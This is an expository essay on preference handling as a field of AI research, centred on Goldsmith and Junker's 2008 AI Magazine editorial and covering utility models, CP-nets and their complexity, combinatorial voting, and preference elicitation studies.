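# Judy Goldsmith and Ulrich Junker on preference handling as a field of AI research

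## What the 2008 editorial argued

Preference handling is the study of how computers represent, obtain and reason with preferences. This branch of artificial intelligence borrows heavily from economics, operations research and philosophy, which had formal theories of preference long before computer science did. Its applications include shopping sites that recommend products, software that configures complicated equipment, automated planners and robots. In Winter 2008, AI Magazine, published by the main American scientific society for AI (AAAI), devoted an issue to the subject. Judy Goldsmith and Ulrich Junker opened the issue with a four-page editorial, "Preference Handling for Artificial Intelligence", on why AI systems need preferences and what researchers must work out to supply them.

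Goldsmith was a professor of computer science at the University of Kentucky. Much of her work concerned computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. Junker worked at ILOG, a French company. When IBM completed its takeover of ILOG on 29 December 2008, it described the company's products as tools for business rules, optimization, visualization and supply chains. ML Anthology's *Junker, Ulrich* lists his publications, including a 2000 paper on preference-based search for scheduling and a 2004 paper on over-constrained problems, in which no solution can meet every requirement. The editorial's main example is also an over-constrained problem.

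Eight survey articles follow the editorial in AI Magazine's *Vol. 29 No. 4* (2009). Two concern elicitation, or ways of finding out what a person prefers. Braziunas and Boutilier write on utilities that break down into parts, and Pu and Chen on product search and recommender systems. Peintner, Viappiani and Yorke-Smith cover interactive systems. Baier and McIlraith (2008), in *Planning with Preferences*, review languages for stating preferences over plans and methods for finding high-quality plans quickly. Ehrgott treats optimization with several objectives, and Rossi, Venable and Walsh treat constraint problems. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczynski connect preferences with nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Chevaleyre, Endriss, Lang and Maudet deal with choices with many interlocking parts, including choices made by a group.

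### A field built on workshops

Researchers on preferences had begun to organise only a few years before the 2008 editorial. They held a workshop at the AAAI conference in 2002, and 37 researchers spent a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, in the summer of 2004. Decision theorists, AI researchers, database specialists and philosophers all worked with preferences, but according to the summary in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Preferences* (2004), there had been "very little interaction" among their fields, and different terminology made it hard for each group to use the others' results. Goldsmith and Junker both attended, as did six of the twenty people who later wrote the special issue's articles.

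The participants agreed to meet again, and workshops followed at large AI conferences in 2005 and 2006. The call for the 2005 meeting, INFORMS's *IJCAI-05 Multidisciplinary Workshop on Advances in Preference Handling* (2005), still described preferences as "a relatively new topic to artificial intelligence". Junker and Kießling (2006), in *Advances in Preference Handling*, reported that the committee accepted 21 of 32 submissions.

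The 2007 workshop in Vancouver, organised by Jon Doyle, Goldsmith, Junker and Jérôme Lang (AAAI, 2007), had the same title as the later editorial. Their report in *AAAI-07 Workshop Reports* (Anand, Bahls and colleagues, 2007) describes a one-day programme of 14 presentations and a closing discussion. Participants said that the community was growing every year but that general awareness of its importance for AI was "still missing", and they discussed new ways to spread their results. A special issue of AAAI's magazine, a little over a year later, fits that aim well.

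The July 2008 meeting in Chicago was the fourth Multidisciplinary Workshop on Advances in Preference Handling, and M-PREF (2008) lists Goldsmith and Junker on its programme committee. In the same year EURO, the association of European operational research societies, established a working group on preference handling, which Junker coordinates. In *M-PREF 2025*, Junker (2025) announced the sixteenth workshop for October 2025 in Bologna. The programme included sessions on voting, team formation and fair division, and two papers that Goldsmith co-wrote. The editorial also announced a new conference on algorithmic decision theory for 2009, and ADT (2026) is its ninth edition.

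### Outcomes, preference relations and utilities

An outcome is a result or option that someone can choose, such as a flight, a camera or the end state of a robot's mission. It is usually described by attributes such as price, weight or departure time. A preference relation orders outcomes from more to less desirable. *Preference Handling*, a tutorial by Brafman and Domshlak from the same period, defines it as a transitive relation ⪰, where *o* ⪰ *o′* means that *o* is at least as desirable as *o′*. Transitive means that if *a* ⪰ *b* and *b* ⪰ *c*, then *a* ⪰ *c*. The relation is total if *o* ⪰ *o′* or *o′* ⪰ *o* for every two outcomes, and partial if some pairs are incomparable.

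Suppose a student can buy a textbook as a new hardcover, a new paperback or a used paperback. If she ranks them in that order, her preference relation is total. Her friend prefers either new copy to the used one but cannot say whether the hardcover's sturdiness makes up for its weight, so his relation is partial. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent buyer would choose whichever new copy was a euro cheaper, while the friend might still be unable to choose.

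A utility function gives each outcome a number, so it can also account for strength of preference and risk. Suppose the student's utilities are 10 for the hardcover, 8 for the new paperback and 0 for the used copy. A shop offers her either the new paperback or a sealed parcel that is equally likely to hold the hardcover or the used copy. The parcel's expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, which is less than 8, so she takes the paperback. If the paperback's utility were 3 instead, her ranking of the three copies would be the same but the parcel would be the better choice, so a ranking alone cannot settle choices under risk.

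In *Representing and Reasoning with Preferences*, which the editorial cites, Walsh (2007) draws the corresponding distinction between cardinal and relational representations. Numbers can also merely record a ranking. Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014) point out in *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* that such numbers have no quantitative meaning and that other numbers in the same order would work equally well.

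### Max Protimesis looks for a textbook

Goldsmith and Junker make their case with a story about Max Protimesis, whose surname is Greek for preference, searching for a textbook. A table in the editorial describes five candidates by year of publication and approach. Max starts with constraints (requirements that a book either meets or fails) but eventually turns them into preferences because he cannot have everything he asked for.

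An invented catalogue with the same two attributes makes the mechanism visible.

| Invented book | Year | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1995 | Logic |
| B | 1998 | Logic |
| C | 2001 | Agents |
| D | 2003 | Agents |
| E | 2006 | Probability |

A buyer insists on a logic-based book from 2002 or later, and the search returns nothing. He can get books D and E if he drops the logic-based requirement, or A and B if he drops the date requirement. The two constraints don't indicate which one to relax, or by how much.

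Suppose the buyer now restates his criteria as preferences. He prefers newer books to older ones, and he prefers logic to agents and agents to probability. Book A drops out because B takes the same approach and is newer, and C drops out against D for the same reason. No other book beats any of the remaining three on one attribute without losing to it on the other, which is the idea behind Pareto dominance. Instead of an empty page, the buyer now has a short list of books that each offer a different compromise. Choosing one takes more information. B is the best choice if approach always comes first, and E is the best if date always comes first. D is the best only if he is willing to trade approach against date.

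Constraints can also be too weak. A request for anything from 1995 onwards returns all five books, including A, which this buyer has no reason to want while B is on sale.

Over-constrained problems were a standard motive for studying preferences. Walsh (2007), in *Preferences*, a talk at that year's AAAI conference, gave them as one of two reasons, along with the conflicting desires of several agents. The story about five books is modest evidence for a formal method, since anyone can look over five books without help and the case for such a method depends on catalogues far too large to read.

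### The argument and its premises

Behind the story is a short argument, which can be set out in four premises:

1. Intelligent systems either act themselves or assist people who act.
2. Acting and assisting both involve choices.
3. Choosing well requires comparing the effects of the options.
4. Preferences supply the comparison.

From these it follows that intelligent systems need preferences, or at least something that does the same work.

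The claim that choice is everywhere in AI is plausible, but it relies partly on a broad use of the word "preference". In the 2007 workshop report, Anand and colleagues include a translation program that must pick among the meanings of a word. Such a program looks for the most likely meaning, which may not be one that anybody wants. Nonmonotonic logic stretches the term in a similar way. Pigozzi and colleagues give the example of someone who expects a Swedish stranger to be tall and blond. This reasoner "prefers" the interpretations in which the world is as normal as possible. The mathematics of orderings covers both plausibility and desirability, which is a good reason to study them together. However, the argument about choosing well concerns desirability, and a guess about a stranger's looks does not express a desire.

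The more serious doubt is whether goals, which AI had relied on from the start, could serve the same purpose as preferences. A goal is a very simple preference relation with two levels, in which all outcomes that meet the goal are equally good and all others are equally bad. The question is therefore whether two levels are enough.

Brafman and Domshlak argue that goals are adequate for certain puzzles but "too crude in general". Someone searching a large database wants the best item but cannot describe it, because she does not know what is available. She will either ask for something unachievable and get nothing, or ask for too little and get something she could easily have improved on. She could adjust the goal and try again, but the space of alternatives may be enormous or even infinite. An autonomous agent, "whether on the web or on Mars", may need its goal in advance, with nobody at hand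 to revise it.

This reply is convincing where it applies. Repeated adjustment works tolerably with a single attribute, since a buyer who keeps lowering her maximum price will soon find the cheapest copy. But five attributes with ten possible thresholds each give 100,000 combinations to try, and she has no rule for moving among them unless she already has some view of how the attributes trade off, which is a preference. Some requirements, however, really do have two levels. A bridge either carries its rated load or does not, and a designer would be wrong to trade that load against cost. Preferences are best understood as an addition to hard constraints, which are still needed to determine which outcomes are admissible.

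Rules are harder to dismiss as an alternative to preferences. A shop could program "offer the newest logic book; if there is none, offer the newest book on agents" and never mention preferences. But this rule contains an ordering, by approach first and then by date. Junker and Kießling had similarly suggested in 2006 that preference models could help to explain and validate the heuristic rules in existing systems. Stating the ordering separately makes it reusable. According to the 2007 report, preferences let a system compare options in advance and then choose well across many problems with different sets of options. The report calls preferences "convenient" and then "essential" for rational choice, but its examples support only the first claim. Preferences would be essential only in the weak sense that any system that chooses consistently behaves as if it had an ordering, whether or not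 its designers wrote one down.

The editorial uses the Mars rover as an example of systems that act and "experience" the consequences of their choices. Taken literally, the word "experience" is too strong, and the argument does not need it. The premise requires only that the effects of choices differ and that someone ranks them. A rover that drains its battery on a detour will do less afterwards, so its choices do affect its own future, but whether that is a loss depends on the mission team, who wanted the photographs. A rover's designers and operators must do this ranking before the machine is out of reach.

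On this view, the rover is closer to the shopping assistant than the division between acting and assisting implies, because both work from somebody else's preferences. The four premises alone do not establish that an agent should follow a user's preferences rather than its own. An agent that chooses for itself needs a preference ordering, while an assistant needs an accurate model of another person's ordering and a reason to follow it. An online bookshop also has preferences, for instance for selling the titles with the highest margin, and the concept of good choice does not require its software to put Max's wishes first. That requires a further premise about whom the system is meant to serve, which the editorial's examples make natural.

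The 2007 report describes someone who generally prefers cheap cameras to expensive ones and light cameras to heavy ones, but buys an expensive, heavy camera because it has other advantages. Her general preferences applied when other things were equal, but the cameras in the shop differed in other ways. A program that treated those preferences as fixed commands would have hidden the camera she wanted. The organisers listed the precise meaning of such reversals as an open question.

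### Five questions and no single theory

Goldsmith and Junker do not offer a theory that would settle these matters. They set out five questions that they take researchers across the field to share:

- how to model preferences
- how to represent them
- how to obtain them
- how to reason with them
- how to compute with them

Modelling means choosing a mathematical object to describe the preferences, such as a partial ordering or a utility function. Representation means writing that object down in a manageable form, which is necessary because there can be too many outcomes to rank one by one. A product with ten attributes and four values for each, for example, has 4¹⁰ possible versions, slightly more than a million. Obtaining preferences means getting them from people, though the editorial also briefly discusses learning them. Reasoning means working out what the known preferences imply, such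 as whether one outcome is preferred to another, and computing means searching for the best possible outcomes.

Economists and decision analysts had already worked on preference models for decades. According to the October 2008 call for papers for a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, AI had added attention to alternatives that combine many parts, to algorithms and their complexity, and to applications where no decision analyst is present. A website, for example, has no analyst to interview users and notice when two of their answers conflict.

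Some accounts divide the field more neatly into representation, reasoning and elicitation. Brafman and Domshlak do so explicitly in their tutorial, which appeared in the magazine's next issue, in 2009. They also offer a common scheme with five elements: a model, queries about it, algorithms that answer the queries, a language in which users state their preferences, and an interpretation that maps statements in the language to models. The scheme roughly matches the editorial's questions but also specifies how the parts depend on one another. For instance, the choice of language depends on what the designer assumes about users' preferences, and the algorithms depend on the language.

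The editorial stresses diversity, and Brafman and Domshlak's tutorial gives a good reason for this. It divides applications very roughly into three classes. Shoppers on a website will give little time and no technical input, so a system must make the most of a few everyday statements. People configuring a product or system they care about will put in more effort and can handle somewhat more technical language. Complex real-world decisions may justify a professional analyst who uses probabilities and full utility functions. A method that suits one of these settings can be useless in another, and a single theory would have to serve all three.

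## Representing preferences and reasoning with them

### Pareto dominance and trade-offs

The simplest way to reason with several preferences at once is to discard every option that is Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. In the editorial's table of five textbooks, Max prefers newer books to older ones. He also prefers a normative approach (how an ideally rational person would choose) to a prescriptive one (how to help real people choose better), and a prescriptive approach to a descriptive one (how people actually choose). Two of the five books are dominated, which leaves a descriptive book from 2006, a prescriptive one from 1976 and a normative one from 1951.

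Among these three, every gain in approach costs Max some decades in date. The editorial nevertheless settles on the 1976 book, a sensible compromise that depends, as with the earlier catalogue, on how much age he would accept for a better approach. Invented scores can represent that trade-off:

| Book | Score for date | Score for approach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, descriptive | 10 | 0 | 10 |
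| 1976, prescriptive | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 1951, normative | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With these scores, the 1976 book has the highest total. If a prescriptive approach were worth 3 instead of 7, the book's total would be 9 and it would come last, even though Max's two rankings would be the same.

Pareto dominance also becomes less useful as the number of attributes grows. A book that is worst on nine attributes is still undominated if it is better than every other book on the tenth.

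### Additive utility and its repair

The totals in the table come from an additive utility function, which gives each attribute its own score and adds the scores up:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ)

Giving each attribute value its own score requires 2*n* numbers for *n* yes-or-no attributes, while a full table of outcomes requires 2ⁿ. With 20 attributes, that is 40 numbers instead of 1,048,576. Finding the best outcome is also easy, because a program can pick the best value of each attribute separately.

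However, an additive function cannot represent conditional preferences. The editorial gives the example of someone who wants mathematical books in hardcover and introductory books in paperback. The first preference requires V(mathematical) + V(hardcover) > V(mathematical) + V(paperback), so hardcover must score higher than paperback. The second requires the opposite, so no scores can satisfy both. Brafman and Domshlak point out that additivity also fixes the strength of preferences, so if milk improves your coffee more than sugar does, it must also improve your tea more than sugar does.

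Generalized additive utility solves this problem by scoring small groups of attributes together, and the groups may overlap. In Brafman and Domshlak's example, the season affects both where someone wants to go on vacation (the beach in summer, a city in winter) and which facilities they want (outdoor pools or saunas). The utility of a vacation is then V₁(location, season) + V₂(facilities, season). With ten locations, ten sets of facilities and four seasons, each term needs 40 numbers, so the two need 80, while a full table needs 400. This form can represent any utility function, since a single term may include every attribute, but such a term needs as many numbers as the full table.

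Optimization becomes harder because a program cannot maximize the two terms separately when V₁ might be highest in summer and V₂ in winter. It has to find the best location and facilities for each season and then compare the seasons. With many overlapping groups, the difficulty depends on how the groups connect.

Auctions where people bid on bundles of goods involve a similar trade-off between compactness and expressive power. In *Preference Handling in Combinatorial Domains*, Chevaleyre, Endriss and colleagues (2008) describe a format in which the auctioneer may add up a buyer's bids for separate bundles. Someone who bids $2 for *a*, $2 for *b*, $3 for *c* and $5 for *a* and *b* together has offered $8 for all three, and cannot limit the total to $7. In another format, the auctioneer can accept only one of a buyer's bids, which lets buyers express any valuation where extra goods never reduce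 the price. But a buyer who values each of 20 items at $1 would need more than a million bids in that format, compared with 20 in the first.

### Conditional preferences and CP-nets

People usually describe their tastes in general statements rather than numbers, and such statements are ambiguous. "For mathematical books I prefer hardcover" could mean that any mathematical hardcover is better than any mathematical paperback, even if the hardcover is thirty years out of date, or it could be about typical books. Brafman and Domshlak favour the *ceteris paribus* ("all else being equal") reading because they consider it the least likely to produce unwarranted conclusions. Under this reading, if two mathematical books differ only in their covers, the hardcover is better.

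In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) built a formal language for expressing conditional preferences. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a graph with one node for each attribute. An arrow from one attribute to another means that the preferred value of the second depends on the value of the first. Each node has a table that ranks the attribute's values for every combination of values of the attributes it depends on.

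In the book example, an arrow runs from type to cover. The cover table ranks hardcover first for mathematical books and paperback first for introductory ones. Suppose the buyer also prefers mathematical books to introductory ones, all else being equal. Together, these statements order all four outcomes:

1. mathematical hardcover
2. mathematical paperback
3. introductory paperback
4. introductory hardcover

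The first outcome beats the second by the rule for mathematical covers, the second beats the third because the two differ only in type, and the third beats the fourth by the rule for introductory covers. Boutilier and colleagues get the same structure from a dinner with two soups and two wines, and call it somewhat surprising that so little information yields a complete ranking.

The ranking also makes type more important than cover. A mathematical book in the wrong cover beats an introductory book in the right one, although the buyer never said which attribute mattered more. This can misrepresent a buyer who only wants the cover to suit the book. If she tries to express this by saying she is indifferent between the two types, all else being equal, her preferences become contradictory. The mathematical hardcover beats the mathematical paperback, which is as good as the introductory paperback.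 The introductory paperback beats the introductory hardcover, which is as good as the mathematical hardcover, so the mathematical hardcover would be better than itself. A designer who asks for "all else being equal" statements has to watch for such cases, because users are unlikely to notice them.

If we add a preference for recent books over older ones, whatever their type and cover, there are eight outcomes, and some pairs are no longer comparable. A recent mathematical paperback has the preferred date, while an older mathematical hardcover has the preferred cover, and the net does not specify which matters more. Of the 28 pairs, 6 are incomparable in this way.

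The best outcome is still easy to find if the graph has no cycles. A program can start with the attributes that depend on no others and follow the arrows, assigning each attribute its best value given the earlier choices. Here it picks a recent mathematical hardcover. If only introductory books are in stock, it fixes that value first and arrives at a recent introductory paperback. Boutilier and colleagues illustrate the method with a medical record whose author has preferences about how to display six items, including scans and notes. When a reader zooms in on part of a CT scan, the program keeps that choice fixed and rearranges the rest, for example replacing a processed X-ray image with the plain one.

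### The difficulty of comparing two outcomes

Dominance testing, which establishes whether one outcome beats another, can be much harder. A program searches for a chain of improvements from the worse outcome to the better one, changing one attribute at each step. For instance, it can start with an older introductory hardcover, switch the type to mathematical and then the date to recent, which proves that a recent mathematical hardcover is better. Boutilier and colleagues proved that in a net without cycles, one outcome beats another exactly when such a chain exists.

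The search can run into dead ends. In another of their examples, a man prefers black to white for both his jacket and his trousers. He wants a red shirt if the two match and a white shirt if they do not. A program has to show that a black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt beats a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt. If it changes the jacket first, the jacket and trousers no longer match, so changing to a white shirt is an improvement and completes the proof. If it changes the trousers to black first, it cannot change them back, because that would make the outfit worse. With many attributes there are many such dead ends, and even the shortest chain can be exponentially long.

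In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008) proved that dominance testing is PSPACE-complete in the general case. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and at least as hard as everything else in it, so a fast method for dominance testing would give fast methods for all the others. Researchers widely believe that no such method exists. Checking whether a net is consistent, meaning that no outcome beats itself, is equally hard.

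Their proof translates planning problems into CP-nets. In STRIPS, a classic format for such problems, each action has preconditions and effects. An action that requires *p* and makes *x* true becomes the rule "given *p*, *x* is better than not-*x*", and a plan that leads from the start to the goal becomes a chain of improvements. Because each improvement changes only one attribute, the proof first splits every action with several effects into single-effect steps and adds variables to track which action is under way. STRIPS planning was already known to be PSPACE-complete, so dominance testing must be at least as hard.

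The theorem concerns CP-nets in general, including those with cycles, and it is debatable how often people need cycles. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also meat with red wine and fish with white. These preferences are coherent, but each choice depends on the other, so no net without cycles over the same two attributes can represent them. Boutilier and colleagues had found it difficult to think of natural cyclic examples, and suggested merging such attributes into one. A single attribute with four meals as its values would work for the diner, but merging many attributes brings back the large tables that CP-nets are meant to avoid.

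For nets without cycles and with yes-or-no attributes, Boutilier and colleagues identified several cases:

- If the graph is a tree, so that each attribute depends on at most one other, dominance testing takes time proportional to the square of the number of attributes.
- If an attribute can depend on several others but the graph has no loops even when one ignores the direction of the arrows, the time is still polynomial, as long as the number of direct dependencies per attribute has a fixed limit.
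- If loops of that kind exist but at most one directed path connects any two attributes, the problem is NP-complete, which already makes a fast general method unlikely.

Despite the theorem, a shopping site with an acyclic net can recommend a product without dominance testing. A program can sort a list of *m* products with *n* attributes so that no product appears below one that it beats, in time proportional to *nm*². For 1,000 books with ten attributes, that is around ten million elementary steps, which a computer can do easily. No other book on the list beats the one at the top, so the site can defend recommending it. A program still faces the hard problem when it must find all the unbeaten options, or prove to a user that one specific product is better than another. Goldsmith and colleagues note that in problems with constraints, the chain of improvements may pass through outcomes that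 violate the constraints.

Preferences are also used more directly in planning. A classical planner looks for any plan that reaches the goal, but Baier and McIlraith observe that users usually care which of the many successful plans they get. Boutilier and colleagues mention that CP-nets could also represent the plausibility rankings used in nonmonotonic reasoning.

### Numbers or qualitative statements

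A utility function would settle the pairs that a CP-net leaves open, such as the recent paperback and the older hardcover. Braziunas and Boutilier use numerical utilities in their article for the special issue. Numbers make trade-offs explicit, and they are necessary when outcomes are uncertain, as with the sealed parcel of textbooks. They also show how much is at stake. If a buyer has found a camera with utility 78 and the best one on the market has utility 80, she can reasonably stop looking. With only a ranking, she would know that a better camera exists, but not how little she would gain by finding it.

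Boutilier and colleagues made the opposing case in 2004, writing that many users lack the patience, and sometimes the ability, to provide a detailed utility function, and that typical users may manage little more than qualitative rankings of a few limited options. Brafman and Domshlak similarly note that people ordinarily say they like vanilla, not that it is "worth $5.2" to them. Boutilier contributed to both lines of work, so the disagreement is better understood as one about which method suits which setting than as a dispute between two groups of researchers.

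Numbers are useful, but shoppers may not be able to provide them accurately. In the table of Max's books, changing one score moved the 1976 book from first place to last. A program that asked Max for that score and treated his answer as exact could easily give him the wrong book. A qualitative system that finds two books incomparable can ask him which he would rather have, and that may be all it needs. This approach doesn't work for decisions with serious risks, such as choosing a medical treatment, where the probability of each result matters.

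### Choices by a group

Group choices with many parts raise further difficulties. Suppose three voters must each say yes or no to a swimming pool, a tennis court and a library, and their favourite combinations are YYN, YNY and NYY. Each proposal gets two votes out of three, so a separate majority vote on each issue produces YYY, which nobody put first. If all three voters think the town can afford only two of the projects, YYY may even be the result they like least.

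Endriss (2024) gives a more extreme example in *Voting in Combinatorial Domains*. YNN, NYN and NNY get three votes each, and YYY, YYN, YNY and NYY get one each. On each issue, 7 of the 13 voters vote no and 6 vote yes, so the result is NNN, which nobody voted for.

Voting on each issue separately can produce a bad result when voters' preferences on one issue depend on another. Chevaleyre and colleagues describe five voters who must decide whether to build a pool and a tennis court. The first two rank the outcomes, from best to worst, as only the pool, only the court, neither, and both. The next two have the same ranking except that they prefer only the court to only the pool. The fifth ranks both first, then only the pool, only the court, and neither. The first four want the pool only if the court is not built, so their answer on the pool depends on the court. If the voters are optimistic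 and each votes for the parts of their favourite combination, both proposals pass by three votes to two, and four of the five get their worst outcome. Building only the pool would have beaten every other combination in a head-to-head vote.

Chevaleyre and colleagues consider five ways around this, all with drawbacks:

- Voters could rank every combination, but ten yes-or-no issues already produce 1,024 of them.
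- They could name only their favourites, but with few voters and many issues, it may well happen that no combination gets more than one vote.
- An organizer could shorten the list of combinations, which gives that person a great deal of arbitrary power.
- Voters could state their preferences in a compact language such as CP-nets, but computing the winner is usually very hard. Research on this approach continues, and *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* (2023) pursues methods that settle for approximate answers.
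- The group could vote on one issue at a time.

Voting on one issue at a time works well if the group announces each result before the next vote and everyone's preferences on an issue depend only on issues already decided. The five voters do not meet this condition, since the first four link the pool and the court in both directions. Announcing the results would still prevent the disaster, but whoever sets the agenda would determine whether the town gets the pool or the court. If the five vote optimistically on the pool first, it passes by three to two, the first four voters then reject the court, and the town gets only the pool. If they start with the court, the same reasoning gives them only the court.

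Voters may also anticipate later rounds and vote strategically. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) showed that reordering the issues cannot completely prevent such paradoxes when voters do this. Anscombe's paradox occurs when most voters are on the losing side on most topics. In *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) studied voters who attach different weights to different topics. They proved that the paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least three quarters across the topics. In the vote on the pool and the court, both majorities were only three fifths.

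## Finding out what people prefer

The methods described so far, for one person or a group, start from preferences that somebody has already stated. Getting people to state them is often the harder job. A product with ten attributes and four values for each has about a million possible versions, and nobody will answer a question about every one. Assuming additive utility reduces the number of questions, but the classic procedure of the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa still takes at least 5*n* − 1 questions for *n* attributes, or 49 for ten.

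The questions are also hard to answer. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011), in *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, give a typical one: all else being equal, is it better to have 30 square metres of space an hour from the city centre or 20 square metres five minutes away? They note that even professionals without training give incomplete, mistaken and inconsistent answers.

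### Gambles and bounds

A standard gamble measures the utility of an outcome by comparing it with a lottery. The analyst sets the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. The person then compares getting outcome *x* for certain with a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst with probability 1 − *p*. The lottery's expected utility is *p*, so the utility of *x* is the value of *p* at which she finds the two equally good.

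The student who gave the hardcover 10, the new paperback 8 and the used copy 0 should be indifferent at *p* = 0.8. But few people could say whether their own figure is 0.8 or 0.7.

A bound query is easier because it needs only a yes or a no. The program picks a value of *p* and asks the user whether she prefers *x* to the lottery. A yes means the utility of *x* is at least *p*, and a no means it is at most *p*. The shop that offered the student a sealed parcel was in effect asking a bound query at *p* = ½. She chose the paperback, so its utility was at least ½. If she also keeps the paperback at ¾ but takes the parcel at ⅞, the paperback's utility lies between ¾ and ⅞. Each question at the midpoint halves the remaining interval, so five of them narrow it to 1/32 of the scale.

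### Choosing a flight with incomplete knowledge

A program can make a good recommendation without knowing exact utilities. Braziunas and Boutilier illustrate this with three flights and two possible utility functions. The table below uses their layout with invented figures. Each utility is what the flight is worth to the traveller in dollars, minus the fare. The program assigns a 60% probability to her hating waiting at airports and a 40% probability to her hardly minding.

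| Flight | If she hates waiting | If she hardly minds | Expected utility | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | $300 | $10 | $184 | $10 | $110 |
| Short stop | $220 | $70 | $160 | $70 | $80 |
| Long stop | $90 | $120 | $102 | $90 | $210 |

Three common decision rules recommend three different flights:

- Expected utility weights each figure by its probability. The direct flight wins with 0.6 × $300 + 0.4 × $10 = $184.
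- Maximin picks the option with the best worst case, which is the long stop at $90.
- Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible loss against the best alternative is smallest. The short stop costs her $80 compared with the direct flight if she hates waiting, and $50 compared with the long stop if she doesn't mind. Its largest regret is therefore $80, the lowest of the three.

Maximin is very cautious here. Its choice guarantees $20 more than the short stop, but a traveller who hates waiting could end up $210 worse off. Minimax regret finds a compromise that is not the best flight under either utility function. It needs no probabilities, which is an advantage if the 60% is a guess. If the figure comes from good data on similar travellers, ignoring it lowers expected utility by $24.

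The program could also ask her whether she minds waiting. If she answers correctly, it can book the direct flight if she does and the long stop if she doesn't, for an expected utility of 0.6 × $300 + 0.4 × $120 = $228. Without asking, the best it can do is $184, so the answer is worth $44. Decision theorists call this the value of information. The program should ask if the question costs the traveller less than $44 in time and annoyance, and otherwise book without asking.

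A question is valuable only if its answer could change the decision. If the program were 95% sure that she hates waiting, the same question would be worth 5% of $110, or $5.50. A program that does not use probabilities can stop asking once the largest regret is small enough to accept.

The calculation also depends on reliable answers. If the traveller gives the wrong answer one time in five, and the program allows for this, the expected utility after asking is only $194, and the value of the question falls from $44 to $10.

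### Preferences that people construct

An unreliable answer in this sense misreports an existing preference. Pu and Chen (2008) doubt that people always have a preference to report. In *User-Involved Preference Elicitation for Product Search and Recommender Systems*, their article for the special issue, they draw on psychological research to argue that people construct their preferences as they see the options. For example, a traveller may not think about where she changes planes until a program proposes an airport she dislikes.

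Questions asked too early can also distort the result. Someone who needs luggage space may ask for a minivan and never see the station wagons that would have suited her. Pu and Chen call the minivan a means objective, since she wants it only for the luggage space.

Their alternative is example critiquing, in which a program shows real options and the user says what is wrong with them. Viappiani and colleagues describe a student who starts by asking for the lowest rent. She would also like an unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university, but has not said so. The program shows her a furnished room for 400 Swiss francs, 17 minutes away. When she objects to the furniture, the program finds the most similar unfurnished place, an apartment for 600 francs, 14 minutes away. She asks for something closer and gets an apartment for 800 francs. She says this is too expensive, and the program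 returns to the one for 600.

This program stores only the current example, so it can keep cycling through the same examples and never show her the one that suits her best, the unfurnished studio for 600 francs, five minutes away. A program that adds each criticism to an explicit model of her preferences reaches the studio after two criticisms.

The choice of examples matters too. If the program shows only the best matches for the preferences a renter has stated, she may see a page of cheap furnished rooms and never think to say whether she wants furniture. Pu, Viappiani and Faltings therefore propose, in *Increasing User Decision Accuracy using Suggestions*, adding options that could become the best if the user stated one more preference.

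In the student's case, the program knows only that she wants a low rent. It assumes a 50% chance that she has an unstated preference about each of the other attributes. For the studio, it estimates the chance that such a preference would lift it above every cheaper option at 50% for the type of accommodation, 20% for distance and 50% for furnishing. The chance that at least one of these happens is

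1 − (1 − 0.5 × 0.5)(1 − 0.5 × 0.2)(1 − 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.49,

which is the highest score in the catalogue of seven. The studio therefore becomes the first suggestion, before she has mentioned either distance or furniture.

### The evidence from user studies

Pu and Chen cite user studies from 2005 in which every user changed at least one initial preference while searching for a product. They explain that there is rarely a product that meets all of a user's initial wishes. The finding is therefore weaker evidence against fixed utilities than it first appears. A student who raises her rent limit from 500 to 600 francs because she found nothing at 500 may have learned about the market without changing how she values money.

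They also describe an experiment from *Integrating tradeoff support in product search tools for E-commerce sites* (2005). Its 28 participants first chose a product and then used a tool that led them through trade-offs, such as what they would have to give up for a lighter camera. Decision accuracy rose by up to 57%. Since everyone used the tool after choosing, some of the gain may have come from taking a second look.

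The study of suggested examples had a better design. Viappiani and colleagues recruited 40 people, mostly undergraduates, to search real listings for student housing. One version of the tool showed six close matches, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. Pu and Chen write that each group evaluated one version, but according to the full report both groups used both versions, in opposite orders. Afterwards the participants went through all 100 listings and picked the one they liked best. A search counted as accurate if it had led to that choice.

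| Group | Accuracy with first tool | Accuracy with second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions second | 45% (without) | 80% (with) |
| Suggestions first | 72% (with) | 67% (without) |

The headline figure of "up to 78%" is the relative increase from 45% to 80%. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the rise, because the other group did no better on its second search. The fairest comparison is between the two groups' first searches, 45% against 72%, since nobody had practised yet. The difference is large, but with about 20 people in each group, chance could account for part of it.

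Suggestions also led people to say more about what they wanted. In a separate online trial with 63 active users, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences during the search, compared with 0.64 for the others. Among the 40 participants, those who missed their favourite on the first search were more likely to find it on the second if they stated more preferences than before (83%, compared with 45% of those who did not).

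In the group that saw suggestions second, the average rent of the chosen apartment rose from about 587 to 613 francs. The authors think that these users discovered attractive features and became willing to pay for them. That may benefit users, but a landlord or a shop could also choose suggestions to get people to spend more.

### Can a fixed utility function survive?

Defenders of utility elicitation have a good reply to most of this evidence. The traveller who objects to an airport may have disliked it all along. On this view, her utility function is fixed but she knows it imperfectly, so a program should represent its own uncertainty about that function, allow for errors and ask about concrete options. The flight example shows how to include errors in the calculation.

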